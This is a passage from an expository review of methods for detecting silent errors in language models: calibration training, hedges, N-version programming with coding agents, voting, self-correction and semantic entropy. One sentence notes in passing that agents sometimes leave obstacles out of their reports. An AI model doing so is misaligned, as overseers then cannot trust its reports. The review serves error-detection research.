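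Models have improved quickly on this test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of Google's leading models at the start of 2026, got 54% of the questions right and guessed on 88% of the rest, which comes to about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. By September, Argon had cut the number of wrong answers by four-fifths, with slightly lower accuracy. Large models therefore don't have to guess heavily. Differences between companies' current models also suggest that how much a model guesses depends a good deal on how developers train it.

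The guessing rate depends partly on the questions. Argon's rate fell from 15% in September to 4% a month later, after Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that most models could answer, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. A faulty answer key can make a right answer look like a guess, which matters most for a model that makes few real errors. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%.

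### Training models to decline or to state their confidence

If rewarding only right answers teaches models to guess, training them on some problems they should decline might correct this. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), who created the unsolvable problems in the table of five models, tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning could reduce a model's refusal rate by more than 80%. When unsolvable problems made up a tenth of the training data, the models regained much of their ability to decline and lost little accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement carried over to other sets of math problems and to factual questions.

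In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They reported 28.9% fewer false answers than with ordinary reinforcement learning. By the penalty formula, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, so it must also give up some right answers. If it declines 100 questions that it has a 40% chance of getting right, it avoids about 60 silent errors and loses about 40 right answers.

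A model can avoid that loss by answering every question and stating its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues rewarded a model for both accuracy and honest confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

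*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

The average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right receives 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, but only 0.21 if it reports 99%. With honest reporting, the average reward is *p*², so the model also increases its reward by finding the answer most likely to be right. This closes the loophole in calibration scores, because a model that always answers wrongly receives at most zero.

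In the experiments, this training made stated confidence much better calibrated without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. To stop errors, a program still has to reject answers whose stated confidence is below a threshold.

All three methods require someone to know the right answers to the training questions, or which questions have none. They can teach a model to recognize the kinds of question on which it tends to fail, but the model has far fewer cues when it has learned something false about a subject it usually gets right.

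### What readers do with a warning

Declining removes the wrong answer, while a hedge such as "I'm not sure" leaves it on the screen and relies on the reader to doubt it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's replies expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They seem to have followed fewer of the wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

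Without such hedges, readers tend to trust models too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's judgments of the answers improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence.

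A hedge also has to reach the person who makes the decision, and rewriting an answer as a standard report can easily drop it, much as agents sometimes leave obstacles out of their reports. Nobody has said whether the chatbot's first answer in the ship case contained a hedge, but if the chatbot had refused, there would have been no answer to rewrite.

These experiments were short, so they don't show what happens after months of mostly false warnings. Older research on alarms gives some idea. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, responding to about half of the alarms if half were true.

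If users of the warning system described at the start behave the same way, they check 57% of flags when 57% are true, and catch about 34 of the 60 flagged errors. With the better model, only 11% of flags are true, so they check 11% and catch fewer than one of the six flagged errors. Readers of chatbot answers may behave differently from people responding to alarms in a laboratory, especially if checking an answer is easy. But a refusal is harder to ignore than a hedge, because the user has no answer to act on without asking again.

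## Experiments on independent versions and voting

When a model has learned something false, nothing prompts it to decline to answer, but a model that learned the truth would contradict it. In the 1970s, engineers hoped to catch errors in ordinary software in a similar way. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write programs for the same specification without consulting each other. The system runs all the programs on each input and compares their outputs or takes a vote. This can expose design faults as long as the teams make different mistakes, and it works best if the programs fail independently.

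### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The students wrote versions of a simple anti-missile program. It reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification beforehand because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it.

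Twenty-seven students, working separately, each wrote a version in Pascal. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong. Most of the 241 were intermediate results that led to the launch decision.

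Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these, eight failed.

To find out how many shared failures to expect by chance, let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which program *i* fails. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

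The probability that only program *i* fails is *P*₀ × *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*). Summing this over all the programs gives *P*₁, the probability of exactly one failure, so the probability that two or more programs fail is *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. For a million inputs, this comes to about 127 shared failures, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and its recent repetition.

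The test statistic measures how far the observed number *K* lies from the expected number in *n* inputs:

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)).

The denominator is the standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation), which is about 11 here. Knight and Leveson got a *z* of 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

### How strangers make the same mistakes

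One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if that point is at an end of the line and 180° if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the second case. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

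Programs can also share a mistake without often failing on the same input. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

Programs can also fail together when their programmers are kept apart and copy nothing from each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program gets a random half of these wrong and everything else right. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

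Voting still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three. The failure counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one input in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

### The dispute with advocates

Avizienis, who later led the work on the 2004 taxonomy, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics mainly objected that the experiment had tested a "casual programming process" and not real N-version programming. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a more elaborate method, with rules for isolating the teams, communication protocols and explicit requirements for diversity.

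Knight and Leveson replied that they had isolated their programmers in the same way as Avizienis's group in Los Angeles had, and that some of theirs were 3,000 miles apart. Their programs also failed less often than those in any of the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. The Los Angeles group's latest experiment had apparently not tested independence. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which Knight and Leveson thought left the programmers less room to write different programs.

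The best evidence came from a separate NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a development method close to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the analysis, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This answers most of the criticism. Knight and Leveson themselves concluded only that independence did not hold for their problem, so calculations that assume it may overestimate reliability. They did not say that N-version programming was useless.

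Another critic, Mark Joseph, raised an objection that matters more for silent errors. Knight and Leveson counted a group as failing whenever most of its programs failed, but Joseph argued that a group releases a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed, since otherwise a program that aborted every time would count as perfectly reliable.

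Both sides had a point. An aircraft may need an output at every moment, but where stopping is safe, a mismatch is much better than a silent error because it reveals that something is wrong. The distinction did not affect the experiment's figures, which stayed the same when the researchers voted on each of the 241 results separately. Each result was yes or no, so any two programs that got it wrong gave the same answer. Programs that return numbers or text have more ways to be wrong, so comparing their outputs can expose errors that a vote on yes-or-no results would miss.

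### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming remained rare because writing three programs costs about three times as much as writing one, but coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, 200 screening tests and a million random inputs. They used five agent systems, with 23 language models in total, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust.

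This gave 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the screen. Most of the other 21 failed conspicuously, as 12 never delivered the required program and 5 delivered one that crashed immediately. The remaining 4 produced programs that ran but gave wrong results.

Of the 48 admitted programs, 27 never failed. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent (*z* = 29.2). Even this understates how closely the failures matched, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs, which inflates the number of shared failures expected by chance. The 13 Pascal programs, which did not include that program, had 419 shared failures, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

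The published counts imply that 18 programs, spanning all three languages, failed on the same 419 inputs. The main cause was a geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should check this by finding the smallest circle that contains the points, but many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

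The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost on a straight line. A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all three, while the circle that passes through all three has its center at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they do not. When the three points form a triangle with no angle above 90°, the two circles are the same, which helps explain how the mistake went undetected in 200 tests.

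Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake looks like bad geometry, since the specification calls for checking whether the points fit. Their other example is a better case of ambiguity. A program can measure the angle at a point from either side, and the specification leaves open which to use. The two angles always add up to 360°, so the choice should not matter, but the prescribed way of comparing rounded numbers gives different results in borderline cases. The Shape of Code notes that people often blame a shared specification when programs make the same mistake, but reports no known published study that tests this.

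Ron and colleagues then worked out how every possible group of three programs would have voted. Single programs failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for groups of three. More than half of the single programs' failures came from the one very bad program, which two better ones can usually outvote. Without it, the averages would have been about 173 and 123, so voting helped mainly by protecting against a single bad program.

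Voting did little about the circle mistake. In 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three, at least two of the programs are among the 18 that made the mistake, so the wrong answer wins the vote on all 419 inputs. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any input. A single Codex program would therefore have done better than the average group of three, though one specification is too little evidence for choosing an agent.

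### How much of the ideal gain remains

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. They counted a program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test, and a group of programs as reliable only if a majority of them were correct on each test.

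Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The researchers also calculated how much voting could have improved reliability if the same programs had failed independently.

| Share of the possible gain achieved | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
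| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

If the programs had failed independently, the reliability of three-program groups would have risen to roughly 0.93. Using different models made the biggest difference, while changing the prompt, the easiest way to get variety, did almost nothing. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, compared with 0.98 for its stronger member alone. The study did not include the largest models, so the best combinations available now may behave differently.

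The programs' failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Voting therefore helped least on these inputs, where a designer is most likely to want protection.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, which required working out which values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways. Most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignoring its layout. The researchers see this as an illusion of diversity. It still helps detect errors, because programs with the same fault but different symptoms will sometimes disagree.

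### Agreement on wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions make answers to questions in ordinary language as easy to compare as the exact outputs of programs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers from two leaderboards, Helm, with 71 models, and one from the company Hugging Face, with 349. For pairs of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

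Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different makers. This suggests that the best models from rival companies are less independent than one would expect from their having different makers. Errors in the answer key may account for some of the pattern. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will seem to share a mistake, and accurate models will do this most often.

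Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. This seems to contradict the finding of Kim and colleagues, who measured how often two wrong answers matched. But Nogueira and colleagues measured how often two programs failed the same test. Strong models might fail together less often and still give the same wrong answer when they do.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar test of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

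Some of the hardest questions were unfair because they depended on a document the models did not have or on a recent court ruling. Others had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and the models tended to prefer a more concrete option. Training models separately doesn't prevent errors caused by a preference that most of them share.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is a little too strong. The vote counted the weakest models' answers equally with the best models', yet it beat 11 of the 15 models and was well above the average accuracy of all 15, about 75%. Voting would be a reasonable choice for someone who did not know which model was best. The researchers also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options,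 at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

None of these figures applies directly to free-text answers, which can be wrong in many more ways, so wrong answers may match exactly less often. The Colombian study included 737 free-text questions, on which no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness, but it did not test voting on them.

Adding more models has a limit, which Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated for true-or-false questions. In their mathematical model, each question has a difficulty that affects every language model, and each language model adds random variation of its own. The correlation *ρ* is the share of the total variation that comes from the common difficulty. As the number of language models grows, their individual variation averages out but the common part remains. If each has accuracy *α*,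 the error rate of the best possible combination approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, even infinitely many models would be wrong about 12% of the time. Three independent models with the same accuracy would do slightly better by majority vote, at about 10%.

A more diverse group of models can beat a more accurate one. Turkmen and colleagues describe a medical question that a group with an average accuracy of 81% got wrong because its GPT models shared an error. A mixed group from several companies, with an average accuracy of 72%, got it right.

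### What a comparison of two models can announce

Suppose two models each answer 10,000 questions and get 1% wrong, and the second model gives the same wrong answer on 40 of the first model's 100 errors. Comparing answers can't reveal those 40 errors, because the answers match. On the other 60, the second model is either right or wrong in a different way, so the answers differ. Comparing answers can therefore reveal at most 60% of the first model's errors.

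The second model makes 60 unmatched errors. If these fall on questions that the first model gets right, the comparison also raises 60 false alarms. The comparison then withholds 120 answers, half of them correct, and releases 9,880, of which 40 are wrong. The error rate among released answers falls from 1% to 0.4%. If the two models' errors were independent, the second model would match at most about one of the first model's 100 errors, and the comparison would detect about 99% of them.

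The 40% is illustrative but plausible. The Helm figure of 60% applies only when both models are wrong. If the second model is wrong on two-thirds of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 40% of the first model's errors.

Greater accuracy does not by itself improve the detection rate. The comparison could even miss a larger share of errors, because training may remove errors that only one model makes more easily than errors that both models learned from the same sources.

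### Majority or unanimity

A system that requires unanimity reports any disagreement among its versions and releases an answer only if they all agree, whereas a majority vote among three or more versions hides the disagreement. Knight and Leveson mention two systems that required unanimity, each with two programs. On the Airbus A310, the system that controlled the slats and flaps on the wings disconnected if its programs differed by more than a set amount for too long. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Both systems could stop safely, because the aircraft could fly and land with backup procedures and a train can wait.

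The figures from the 2026 repetition are detailed enough to calculate how the two rules would have compared. The table gives averages over all possible groups of three programs.

| Per million inputs | Majority vote | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result released | 131 | at most 20 |
| Stopped, though most programs were right | 0 | about 880 |
| Stopped when most programs were wrong | 0 | at least 111 |

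Requiring all the programs in a group to agree would have removed about 85% of the silent errors. Only 816 groups consist entirely of programs that fail on the same 419 inputs. In every other group, at least one program would have revealed the circle mistake by disagreeing. About eight in nine stops would have been false alarms, but the programs were so reliable that the rule would have stopped only about one input in a thousand, and a person could probably check those.

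Requiring unanimity leaves far more questions unanswered when the versions are less accurate. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on five, so they could have been unanimous on at most 100 questions and wrong on at most five of those. The error rate on those questions would be no more than 5%, compared with 9.5% for the best single model, but at least two-thirds of the test would go unanswered.

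### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favor of voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A single error spoils the solution, and a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand errors.

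Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. It uses a new call to the language model for every move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position.
2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and then goes on to the next move.

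If the model is right with probability *p* and always gives the same answer when it is wrong, a lead of *k* votes selects the right answer with probability

*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

With *p* = 0.999, a lead of two votes picks the wrong move about once in a million moves, so the whole task would contain about one error. A lead of three picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole task is about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks do not need many more votes per move. MAKER solved the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training for reasoning.

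The formula assumes independent votes. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 positions, and no position produced an error in both runs. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would contain around ten errors. If 40% of them tended to recur, the chance of no overlap would be below 1%. The model's errors on this task were therefore mostly random slips. A few moves were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

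Discarding malformed answers helped with these harder moves. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model had become confused. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they often made both of the first two votes on a move wrong. An earlier version of the software tried to repair badly formatted answers and let through more of these double errors. Repairing a malformed answer removes a conspicuous sign that something has gone wrong but leaves the wrong move in place.

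The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every prompt includes a correct strategy, so the model only has to follow it. The strategy determines a single right move for each position, and a program can check exactly whether two answers match. The researchers could also measure the model's error rate in advance because they knew all the right moves. They acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle, but chose it to test whether models can carry out long instructions reliably.

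In other tasks, the method works only if someone can divide the work into small steps and the model gives the right answer to each step more often than any other answer. Otherwise, voting makes errors more likely. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, waiting for a lead of three votes selects the right answer only 23% of the time, and waiting for a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. An agent that handles refunds could use this method to copy order numbers and add up amounts. But it would also have to decide whether a customer who was charged for two lamps had meant to buy both, and if the model usually gets that wrong, more votes will make the wrong decision more likely.

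## Experiments on self-checks and on checks by a second model

More votes don't help when a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time. Another approach is to check the answer for signs of a mistake, using either the program or model that produced it or a second model.

### Checks that students added to faulty programs

In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) asked 24 graduate students to add checks to eight faulty programs from Knight and Leveson's anti-missile experiment. Each student first designed checks from the specification alone, then read a program and added checks to its code. A check might, for example, raise an alarm if a distance came out negative.

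The researchers then ran the programs and classified the checks. A check was effective if it raised an alarm when the program had made an error, and ineffective if it examined the faulty part of the program but raised no alarm. Other checks raised false alarms, which were common because a check is also a program and can have bugs. Some checks would have caught an error if the student had put them elsewhere in the code. The students' results varied greatly, and checks based only on the specification caught fewer errors than a mix of specification-based and code-based checks.

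The checks also exposed faults that voting among 28 versions had missed across a million inputs. Voting compares only final results, so it misses a wrong intermediate value when the program still gives the right result. A check inside the program can detect the wrong value directly. Voting on intermediate values is difficult because separately written programs compute different ones, and forcing them to match would defeat the purpose of writing the programs separately.

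One student's check completely reimplemented the program and compared the two results, which made it N-version programming with two versions. It caught only 13 of 80 failures. On the other 67, both versions failed identically, which is the usual weakness of N-version programming.

Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005), in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, later tested output checks on thousands of programs that contestants had written for the same specifications in a programming contest. The checks were most effective for unreliable programs and brought relatively little benefit for reliable ones, probably because crude faults tend to produce impossible results, which are easy to check for, while the faults left in a reliable program tend to produce plausible ones.

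### Asking a model to review its answer

The simplest self-check is to show a language model the question and its own answer, then ask it to look for mistakes and answer again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new information, such as test or search results.

Early results were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that having GPT-4 review its own answers once lowered its accuracy on school math problems from 95.5% to 91.5%. Some earlier studies that reported gains had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

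Results from newer experiments are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models. Reviewing their own answers lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage of text, 10 of 28 on school math, and 9 of 26 on problems about telling causes from correlations. On the yes-or-no questions, Zhang also tried five wordings of the review request on 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy; a neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pushed the model harder to change its answer lowered it more.

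The effect of review depends on how often the model was right in the first place. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that review corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*,

which is positive only if *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *h*). The table shows three of Zhang's cases.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
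|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school math | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, yes-or-no questions | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so few right answers that review still raised its accuracy a lot. Review would have raised the larger one's accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of its first answers had been right.

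Review can also leave accuracy unchanged. OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 math problems right both before and after review. The software prompted the model to keep or change each answer, but none of the 1,301 answers that the software could read changed, although 768 were wrong. In 432 cases, the model made no explicit decision, and the software treated this as approval. An engineer more concerned about silent errors could have made the software flag those answers instead.

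### Using a changed answer as a warning

These experiments replace the first answer with the second, so a user who sees only the final answer can't tell when the model has changed its answer. A system could instead withhold the answer whenever the two differ. On yes-or-no questions, comparing the two answers detects every change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as long as both replies are clear.

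Zhang's counts for Llama-3.1-70B can be used to estimate the effect of withholding answers that the model changes on a second pass. The model changed 122 of its 349 wrong answers and 159 of its 2,921 right ones. Withholding these would catch 35% of the errors, but would also hold back 5.4% of the right answers. The error rate among released answers would fall from 10.7% to 7.6%. Fewer than half of the withheld answers would be wrong. For Olmo-3.1-32B, about 71% of the withheld answers would be wrong, but they would include only 21% of the model's errors. The second pass can therefore provide a modest warning system for the Llama model, even though it slightly lowers that model's accuracy.

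Zhang also tested whether a program could decide in advance which answers to review, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only the answers the program selected raised it to 86.0%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that the program's training and test questions were properly separate. Even when the choice to review always, never or selectively was made separately for each model and task, accuracy fell below that of the first answers in 10 of 82 cases.

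### Where review works best

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task. The clearest gains came on satisfiability problems, which ask for a set of true and false values that meets a long list of conditions. Finding such a set can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Self-review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without turning any right answers wrong, and across all the models it turned right answers wrong on at most 2.1% of the problems.

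The result was different on expert-level multiple-choice questions. For the Gemini Pro model that Stav and colleagues tested, review corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions and made right answers wrong on 9.3%. The answers to another 55% were wrong both before and after review.

The researchers then had two language models rate the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark by how easy their answers are to verify. The ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from review. This fits the mathematics of certifying algorithms, because an answer to a satisfiability problem is its own witness. But an ordinary program can check that witness perfectly in a fraction of a second, so a model reviews its own work most reliably on tasks where the user has a better check.

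Stronger models may also benefit less from self-correction. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and fixing it, and reports that weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger model did. It attributes this to stronger models making deeper errors, which are harder to fix. A more favorable study, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), found consistent improvement in reasoning models, though each further round of review added less.

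### The same error from the model and from a user

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (*Self-Correction Bench*, 2025) separated these explanations by giving models the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the researcher writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply and lets the model continue.

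A model's "blind spot" is the fraction by which its success rate falls when errors are presented as its own instead of the user's. If a model reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of those presented as its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

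Tsui traces this to training. Developers train ordinary chatbots on collections of example replies that are mostly polished answers, and at least half of the replies in the collections Tsui examined contain no word such as "wait" or "however". Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and the median reply contains 30 of these words in one collection of their output and 170 in another. Further training on just 5,306 reasoning examples reduced one small model's blind spot by 76%, although the tests were mostly about math and most of the examples were not.

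Adding the word "Wait" after the error worked even better, reducing the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors presented as its own, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%. With reasoning mode on, it recovered from 89.4%. However, every problem in these tests contained an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Zhang's results suggest that this could be a serious problem.

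The errors were also planted, and most of them were mistakes the models could recognize. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, and moving an error to another part of the conversation would not supply that knowledge.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, so that the answer looks like someone else's. This takes little effort and may avoid the blind spot, but the model will still have the same false beliefs.

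### Disagreement among repeated samples

Kalai and colleagues had models answer twice and decline if the answers differed. Semantic entropy extends this idea to many answers and allows for differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with random sampling on.
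2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Calculate the share *pᵢ* of the answers in each group *i*.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, and flag the answer if this is above a threshold.

Suppose someone asks when a small railway bridge opened. Three of ten samples give 1887, two give 1889, two give 1891, and the other three give 1878, 1893 and 1902. The entropy is about 2.45 bits, not far below the maximum of 3.32 for ten different answers, so the system flags the answer. The model has apparently learned the rough period when people built such bridges but not the year this one opened.

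Now suppose the question is what year a treaty dates from. The right year is 1846, but the model's training text often gave 1848. All ten samples give 1848, in wordings such as "1848" and "The treaty dates from 1848", so they form one group and the entropy is zero. It would also be zero if all ten gave the right year, so no entropy threshold can separate the two cases.

Repeated sampling can expose a falsehood that a model gives most of the time but not always, and that a majority vote would accept. If a model gives the same wrong year 80% of the time, ten samples will all agree only about 11% of the time. At 95%, they will all agree about 60% of the time. However, right answers that the model gives 80% of the time will look equally doubtful. Questions with several right answers also cause false alarms, since ten samples might correctly name ten different towns on the Danube.

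Farquhar and colleagues measured how often semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79, while entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69. They designed the method to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and explicitly excluded errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong.

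Grouping answers can be too crude if some are close in meaning but not equivalent. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how similar answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups, so ten closely related answers count as less uncertain than ten unrelated ones. To avoid generating ten answers for every question, Kossen, Han and colleagues trained a simple classifier in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024). It uses the model's internal activations while the model writes one answer to predict whether repeated answers would differ in meaning, and it adds almost no computation. But it learns to predict disagreement, not falsehood, so even a perfect version would miss an error the model repeats consistently, such as the treaty's date.

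### Reading a model's internal activity

A classifier called a probe can also learn to predict errors directly from a model's activations. The usual kind multiplies each activation at some layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Probes are the closest counterpart of the 1990 checks that read a program's internal state, but the students could read the code and work out which values were impossible, whereas a probe has to learn from labeled examples what an error looks like.

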